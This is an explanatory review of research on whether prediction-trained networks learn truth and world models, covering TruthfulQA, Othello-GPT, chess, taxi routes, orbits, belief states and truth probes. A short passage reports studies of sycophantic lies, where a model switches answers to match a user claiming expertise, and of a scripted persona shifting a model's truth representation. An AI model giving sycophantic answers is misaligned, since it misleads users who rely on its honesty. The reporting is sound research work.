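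Lin and colleagues added results for several later models, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored higher, though still well below the human participant. But OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on human feedback, as developers have done with most chatbots since, so a high score from such a model doesn't show whether training on prediction alone now favours true answers.

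A small amount of further training can greatly change how often a model answers truthfully. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained the chat model Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, yet the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

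Some of this gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. But untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so training on one set of questions did affect answers to the other.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi and colleagues explain this with their persona hypothesis. Some authors are right about many subjects, and they share other traits, such as writing formally. A model that recognises this kind of author can predict what they will say about vaccines from how they write about the weather. Further training on true answers then teaches the model to write like these authors, and it does not need to relearn each fact.

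They tested the idea by training small networks on equations from four imaginary authors. Each mathematical symbol had a true meaning and a false one, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1, depending on which meaning the author used. In the first version, two authors were usually right about every symbol and the other two were usually wrong. In the second, each author was right about different symbols. A probe could more easily predict whether a network was about to give a true answer in the first version, where an author who was right about one symbol was likely to be right about the rest.

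Learning a general category of truth helps a model predict text when the same people tend to be right about different things. Training did not reward Andreas's encyclopedia network for learning one, because no group of authors was reliably right.

### Judging one statement to predict the next

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to distinguish true from false statements without stylistic clues. The paper assumes only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a document says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that classifies this as false can assign a higher probability to the document later claiming that the Earth is flat.

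Evidence for the assumption comes from 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. The sentence "The company did not sign the deal" can be true even though the signing would be labelled false.

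Most of the paper concerns an artificial language in which every document has four parts: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first attribute to find out whether it should expect the second to be correct. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the second one by almost

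−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.8, the saving is 0.50 nats, the same as the saving from knowing the kind of author in the multiplication example. If ρ is 0.99, the saving is only 0.06 nats.

The researchers then worked out how a very simple transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can make this check. Theirs has one layer. It keeps a running summary of the document as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each word it reads adds something to that vector:

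1. When the network reads "capital of France", it adds a component for the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts one for the subject itself.
2. When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse. It subtracts the component for "Paris" and adds one for the subject that Paris belongs to, the capital of France.
3. If the attribute is correct, these contributions largely cancel out. If the document says "Rome" instead, they do not, and the vector is longer.
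4. When the network reads "Churchill's nationality", it adds a component for "British". A final step rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. After a true statement the vector contains little else, so "British" stands out and the network predicts it confidently. After a false statement, the leftover components take up much of the length, and the prediction is less certain.

As a result, a flat boundary separates true documents from false ones in the vector's space. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without the rescaling, this model would have no such boundary at the first attribute.

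A version of the network that learned all its own weights, with ρ set to 0.99, memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. It then predicted the correct second attribute almost with certainty, even in false documents. A linear classifier suddenly became able to separate true documents from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident about the correct attribute in false documents.

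The sizes of the rewards fit this order. With 512 possible attributes, memorising the facts reduces the loss on the second attribute by about 6.1 nats, roughly a hundred times the reduction from judging whether the first statement is true. The separation still appeared when only one document in a thousand was false, but it took longer. When no document was false, this network never learned it. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences about people, languages and places went through the same two phases.

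Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta trained on ordinary text. They asked it to complete sentences about which languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower when two false sentences came first than when two true ones did. A truth probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Shifting the model's activations towards those typical of true sentences tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

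These checks agree with the theory, but they do not show that Llama learned to separate truth from falsehood for the reason the theory gives. A model might also just continue the pattern of wrong languages in the earlier sentences. In the artificial language, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows its subject, so a misconception that most documents repeated would count as true, and the same mechanism would classify an author who corrected it as unreliable.

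### Random errors and consistent ones

The multiplication example suggests that random errors are harder to learn than errors that follow a rule. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, including arithmetic, factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. One corpus had random errors, and another had coherent errors, where all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

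Researchers usually measure a preference for the truth by checking whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that a model can pass this test without preferring the truth. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each error, so it passes every time. The revised paper therefore compares the correct solution with all the errors that the program could have produced:

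share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false)).

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors there are.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise test passed | Random errors: share on correct solution | Coherent errors: share on correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
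| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, a much smaller preference than the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models scored below 50%, but this does not mean that they preferred errors, because small models give some probability even to errors they have never seen. In a related experiment, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% even though its training text contained no errors.

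With coherent errors, no model preferred the correct solution. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

A model that minimised the loss on these problems would score exactly 50%, because half of the solutions are correct. The loss therefore does not reward the extra nine points in the 59.0% score. They more likely arise because correct solutions are easier for a network to learn. One rule predicts all of them, while the network has to memorise random errors one at a time.

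An earlier version of the paper explained the preference by compression. A model with a lower cross-entropy loss can also store the text in fewer bits, so training might favour the correct rules because they are a compact way to store many solutions. If so, a false system that takes more bits to describe should get less probability. Two experiments tested this, and both failed to support it:

- Krestnikov increased the number of false rules and chose between them at random. With ten rules instead of one, the smallest model passed the pairwise test 90% of the time, up from 47%. But the share on the correct solution fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.
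- Krestnikov then used a single false rule and increased the number of constants a model had to store to apply it, from 1 to 64. In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against only the error that actually appeared rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against all the possible errors, it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both cases, the models could not predict which error would appear, so they spread their probability over several. Under the usual tests, this counted as a preference for the truth. Krestnikov cannot explain one exception in the second experiment. With one constant, the false rule was as consistent as any of the coherent ones, yet models of every size preferred the correct solution.

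Whether a model could predict the error did make a difference. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared. The models could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. Still, the models gave the correct solution more probability than the error that matched the digit. The lower share may therefore reflect less certainty about the correct solution rather than a preference for the false one.

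Models also prefer a coherent error more often when it is more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair because each problem has only one possible error. But nothing else in these corpora depends on the correct rule. In ordinary text, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with receipts, measurements and engineering tables, and a model that used the correct rule could also predict those.

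## Do networks trained on sequences learn the process behind them?

Most sequences come from a process that a reader cannot see directly. The moves in a chess game depend on where the pieces stand, and a taxi's turns depend on the street map. A network that learned the process could use it to predict the sequence, but a network might also predict well from simpler patterns, such as taxis usually going straight. Researchers have tested whether networks learn the process by using processes they know completely, so they can compare a network's internal states with the process's real states.

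### What good prediction requires

A hidden Markov model is a simple description of such a process. At each step, the process is in one of several hidden states, outputs a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in. Someone who sees only the tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the belief state. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state j:

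b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(x, j | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ b(i) T(x, k | i).

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and T(x, j | i) is the probability that a process in state i outputs x and moves to state j.

Suppose the tokens are a taxi's turns and the hidden state is its location. At corners A and B, the driver goes north or east with equal probability. East of A is a crossing where the same two choices are again equally likely. East of B is a river, where the driver can only go north. Suppose the earlier turns leave A and B equally likely, and the taxi then goes east and north. The probability that it started from B rises to two thirds, because every taxi at the river goes north but only half of those at the crossing do.

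A model can predict the next turn just as well without distinguishing whether the taxi is at A or B, but it needs to distinguish them to predict the turn after that well. Suppose the earlier turns reveal the corner, and taxis visit both equally often. After a turn to the east, a model that distinguishes which corner the taxi came from has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.35 nats. A model that treats the two corners as the same place gives north a probability of 75%, and its average loss is 0.56 nats.

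Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that if two belief states differ in what they imply about any part of the future, the difference will eventually affect the prediction of some next token. A recurrent network carries forward only a summary of what it has read, so it must keep all such differences to predict as well as possible. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens and could work out the difference later, so experiments are needed to determine whether transformers keep belief states.

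Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. One of the Markov models had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The belief states that an ideal predictor passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct belief states, and the map's output showed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

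Belief states and next-token predictions have nearly the same geometry in that process, so it can't show which of the two a network represents. The researchers therefore also used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

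These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the researchers did not alter the belief states to see whether the network used them. Good prediction also does not require a linear representation of the belief states. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the random-bit process perfectly without one.

### Board games

In a game such as chess or Othello, the moves so far determine the position exactly, so the belief state is the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a test of state tracking because the real state is always known and, with suitable notation, researchers can use simple prompts to test how well a model tracks the board.

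*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examines the inside of a network trained on Othello. Players take turns putting black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but working out their colours takes some computation.

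The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the sequence of squares played, not the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Simple memorisation does not explain this accuracy, since a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

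A two-layer probe could read whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have seen in training.

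Simpler linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained on those labels was right 99.6% of the time. These categories help predict moves because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's record of who owns a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

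These edits are the kind of test for use that Harding proposed, and they are much stronger evidence than the probes alone. The result also does not seem to depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks to read chess games one character at a time, using 16 million games between people rather than random games. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then edited the network's internal board to remove a piece it was about to move, without changing the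 list of moves it had read. With this change, the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

This network also represented the players' skill. A probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Knowing how good the players are helps predict their moves, including their mistakes. When a game began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of the time against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a vector for high skill to its activations raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network processed the random moves as evidence of weak players and therefore predicted weak moves. It could play better than it did, but its training had rewarded it for predicting the moves that players of that apparent skill would make.

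### A street map that does not fit together

A network can nearly always predict a legal next step and still have learned little about the process. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

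"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the starting point and the destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. All three produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes could identify the current intersection in over 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the real shortest route in 97% of new trips.

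Vafa and colleagues then tested longer continuations. They counted a continuation as allowed by a network if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

- **Compression** compares two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. A network should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route, and the pair failed if the network rejected any of them after the other.
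- **Distinction** compares routes that lead to different situations, using continuations that are possible in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that are real.

They applied the same tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also introduced detours, sometimes replacing the network's choice with another legal one and letting it continue.

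| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid sequences with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi: simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello: random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

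The network trained on shortest routes gave valid routes 99% of the time without detours, and 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour.

The compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 turns, so a network that was inconsistent at only one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. The network trained on random walks failed roughly that often, but it passed every time when the researchers checked only one turn ahead. A network trained on shortest routes could also have low recall even with a perfect map, because it is trained to give almost no probability to a street that exists but leads the wrong way.

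But the random-walk network's errors reflected something more systematic than random slips in following a correct map. The researchers reconstructed a street map from the network's routes. Some of its streets ran in directions their labels ruled out, and others could exist only as flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the network's own error rate, and reconstructed a second map from those, which was much closer to the real one.

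### Orbits without gravity

Even a network that predicts a process almost perfectly may not have learned anything it can apply to a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted future positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

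Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explains the forces that produce them. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces, starting with 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network whose predictions already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples.

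The network predicted forces poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not depend on distance. A simple model that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law, so the examples did not cause the failure.

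*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, without indicating that neighbouring tokens stood for nearby places. The network had to learn this from scratch and did so only roughly, so a circular orbit appeared in its internal map as a blurred cloud. A network that cannot represent distance accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

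Liu and colleagues instead gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Networks given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler did. When networks were given only the last few positions, their activations came to represent Newton's forces. A network given the whole orbit can predict it with either method, so accurate prediction alone does not favour Newton's.

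### Many small rules

The Othello edits show that the network uses information about the board, but not how it computes that information. A person would replay the moves one by one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it cannot replay a game that way when the game can last 60 moves.

It seems to rely instead on many local rules that it applies in parallel. For example, when a player puts a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the new disc may have captured the others, but when it is wrong, other rules have to outweigh it. Other parts of the network respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, or to how far the game has gone. In the orbit paper, Vafa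 and colleagues cite this "bag of heuristics" reading to support their view that networks often lack a coherent world model.

Nanda and colleagues found further signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But the network still used its representation of the board in late positions, since editing that representation changed the predicted moves.

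A large collection of local rules can still be a world model in the sense used here if it predicts well. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games handled detours almost perfectly, and edits worked even on impossible boards. Local rules are a greater problem when the training data covers a narrow range of situations, because rules that work together in those situations may conflict in others.

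### Which distinctions lower the loss?

The same incentive can produce both the successes and the failures. Telling two situations apart lowers the loss only if it changes the predictions for sequences that occur in training. In the river example, knowing which corner the taxi came from lowers the loss very little if taxis rarely pass that way.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole set of rules if it identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence. The failures they found are consistent with this, because training covers only some of the possible sequences, and a network can have almost the lowest possible loss on those while being wrong about the rest.

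Training on random games or random walks rewards a network for knowing the rules in detail. Every legal move is equally likely, so any mistake about which moves are legal raises the loss, and random games also reach positions that sensible players would avoid. Training on championship games mostly rewards predicting what good players choose. Shortest routes never include a driver recovering from a wrong turn, so training on them doesn't reward a network for learning what to do after one.

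The amount of data may also matter. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games used for training by more than 100 to one, and there were about 30 times as many random walks as shortest routes. But the network trained with simulated traffic was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and did no better, so more data of the same kind was not enough there. Karvonen showed that training on a large collection of human games can produce a usable internal board, but he did not run the compression test.

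The same incentive helps explain the compression failures. If a network predicts correctly after two different routes to the same corner, representing both routes as ending at the same place does not lower its loss further. Doing so can help indirectly, because what the network learns about the corner from one route then applies to the other.

The most direct evidence comes from the orbit paper, in which Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on Othello. After further training on small new tasks, all five tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. One kind of network, trained to draw the whole board, often got discs wrong but had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, since the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one.

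This selectivity is not necessarily a defect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as capturing only the aspects of an environment that are useful for prediction or decisions. A network trained to predict will keep what was useful for predicting its training data, which may not be what a later user needs. When two ways of predicting achieve the same loss, the network's architecture can determine which one it learns, as the orbit experiments show. Activations can also contain information that training never rewarded. Even in a network with random weights, a probe could identify the contents of about 75% of chess squares.

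### Larger models and ordinary text

Most of these networks are tiny and read only one kind of sequence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 letters, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 different hidden Markov models. Thirty of these processes were new, so they were unlikely to have been in the training data.

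Here a language model has to work out which process is producing the letters and keep track of that process's current state. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear probes could read the belief state from the model's activations, and the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions became much worse when the new values were for an unrelated belief state, but stayed about as good as before when they were for the correct one.

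The researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well, so the results do not show how often this happens. The models' outputs were also less impressive than the probe results. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters. In most cases its activations contained enough information to predict better than it did, so it did not fully use the estimate it had built.

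*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which had a 95% chance of staying the same at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea controlled this process, he could calculate the best possible belief state at every token.

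He then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. A probe could identify the current state from the network's activations 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the process would manage 76%, and guessing would give 12.5%. The probe's fit to the ideal belief state was moderate, with an R² of 0.49.

A second network, trained on documents in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. The two networks did equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the order of the ring could not help. The first network's advantage therefore probably came from learning how one state leads to the next. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the hidden state, but this was enough for the network to learn to track it. Jerpelea did not test whether changing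 the network's estimate would change the words it predicted.

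## Do language models represent truth, and do they use it?

Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the colour of each disc, but truth is a more abstract property. Statements about cities, comets and companies can all be true, although they have little else in common. A model can have accurate information about a subject without representing whether a statement about it is true. It might complete "Tripoli is a city in" with "Libya" by retrieving the country, without computing any property that this sentence shares with a true sentence about comets. A general marker of truth could still help a model predict text, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. Researchers use probes to look for such a marker.

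### Training a truth probe

The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each one through the language model, and records the activations at the last word, because information in these models flows only forward and activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement. The probe receives the recorded activations, without the words, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to bring this number close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged.

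A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called a truth direction, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along this direction. If the direction represents truth, the probe should work on new subjects and new kinds of sentence. Shifting the model's activations along the direction, known as steering, should also change the model's output as a change of belief would.

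Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on Facebook's language model OPT-6.7B. They used 6,084 statements about six subjects and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found something more general than facts about animals or cities. But Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the probes' outputs also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

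Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels, so that a probe could also learn from statements whose truth nobody knows. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probe's output, the loss for each pair is

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first part of the loss penalises the probe if its two outputs don't add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second part penalises the smaller output for being above zero. Together they push one output toward 0 and the other toward 1, so the outputs don't measure how confident the model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and training can reduce this to 0.0001 by moving the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's own uncertainty.

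Accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. It was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as the GPT series.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method that relies on labeled statements. They took the average activations for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and used the difference as the truth direction. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and their probes transferred well between datasets. Steering along the direction made a model more likely to call a false statement true, which is some evidence that the model uses this direction.

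### Sentences containing "not"

None of Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers. For the last column, they also trained the probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other subject.

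| Subject | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than chance on negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right on only about 18% of them, so these probes did respond to the word, but far too weakly.

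Contrast-consistent search did no better. The probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method does not determine which end of the scale means "true". In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, for instance, they gave sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04, which satisfies both parts of the loss. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide this difference, but the same rescaling did not hide it in LLaMA 30B.

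Later probes handle negation better. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent truth in two dimensions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses when they do. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can learn a mixture of the two and then fail on negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was right about 94% of unambiguous statements when applied to a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

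The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on layers 4 to 10 classified simple statements almost perfectly but misclassified almost all of their negations. Probes on the middle layers worked on both. A plausible explanation is that early layers represent whether "Paris" and "France" go together before the model has combined this with the word "not". This can't fully explain the results for LLaMA 30B, where the probes failed in late layers. That model may have been too weak, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

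### Coherent answers about something else

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no amount of coherence would be enough to identify truth. Let x be any sentence and P any property, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe could therefore output the first probability for x and the second for its negation, and the two would add up to 1, just as they would for truth. Such a probe has to treat negated sentences differently from other sentences, and the probes on LLaMA 30B could tell the two apart. Some properties meet the condition without this distinction. If most people agree on a question, they believe either the sentence or its negation but not both, so the probabilities for "most people believe this" also add up to 1.

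Checking more of the laws of probability would rule out some of these properties. Majority opinion, for example, can be inconsistent across several related statements. But truth in a consistent imaginary world also obeys every law, so coherence can't distinguish that world from ours.

Labels don't fully solve this problem, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* says its probes probably capture an overlap between truth and common opinion. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that labels reflect what the researchers know, which may differ from what the model has learned. A model that has never encountered the city of Bissau may have no basis for treating a statement about the city as true or false, but a two-way probe must classify the statement as one or the other.

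### Different kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether one direction works for every kind of truth. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics. A probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four.

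The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gave one answer when asked neutrally but switched to another when a user who claimed expertise preferred it. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. So a shared direction exists, but a probe trained on plain facts doesn't necessarily find it.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the shared direction, which is best for detecting truth, lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the shared direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, or that it is a combination of specific directions and doesn't itself help produce answers.

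### Truth directions in context

A representation of belief should change with relevant context. If a model reads that four children are playing in water, it should treat "The children are wet" as more likely. Schouten and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 and OLMo models and found that the probes responded to relevant premises, but also to unrelated premises and strings of random characters, neither of which should affect the answer.

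The changes can be much larger in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. True and false answers then swapped sides along the truth direction. The probe may have learned only which answer was expected, so the researchers trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, with the correct labels in each case.

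The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one of them, the earlier turns were a script that the researchers had inserted, not text Gemma had written. The model's side of the script described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more true than correct ones. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to 0%, while it still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly.

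Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories changed the representations much less. This is consistent with training a model to predict text by many authors, since what the current speaker would assert is more useful for prediction than what is true. It also means that a probe can classify a false claim as true because of what came earlier in the conversation.

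### The true answer or the likely one

A truth direction might also reflect how likely the model is to give an answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated truth from likelihood in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They trained some probes on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer much more probability than the wrong one, and others on pairs in which it favoured the wrong answer. All the labels were accurate. On the same new questions, the first set of probes picked the correct answer more often than a simple baseline that used the answers' probabilities, and the second set picked it less often. This held for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

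They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to identify which one the model considered more likely. These probes still tended to select correct answers on new questions, although their training data contained no correct answers. Similarly, a steering vector built to favour correct answers favoured them only when the model already did, and otherwise pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

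These reversals don't prove that the direction has nothing to do with belief. When a model is mistaken, a representation of its beliefs should follow the mistake. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, even define a model's degree of belief in a proposition p by its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?":

belief in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

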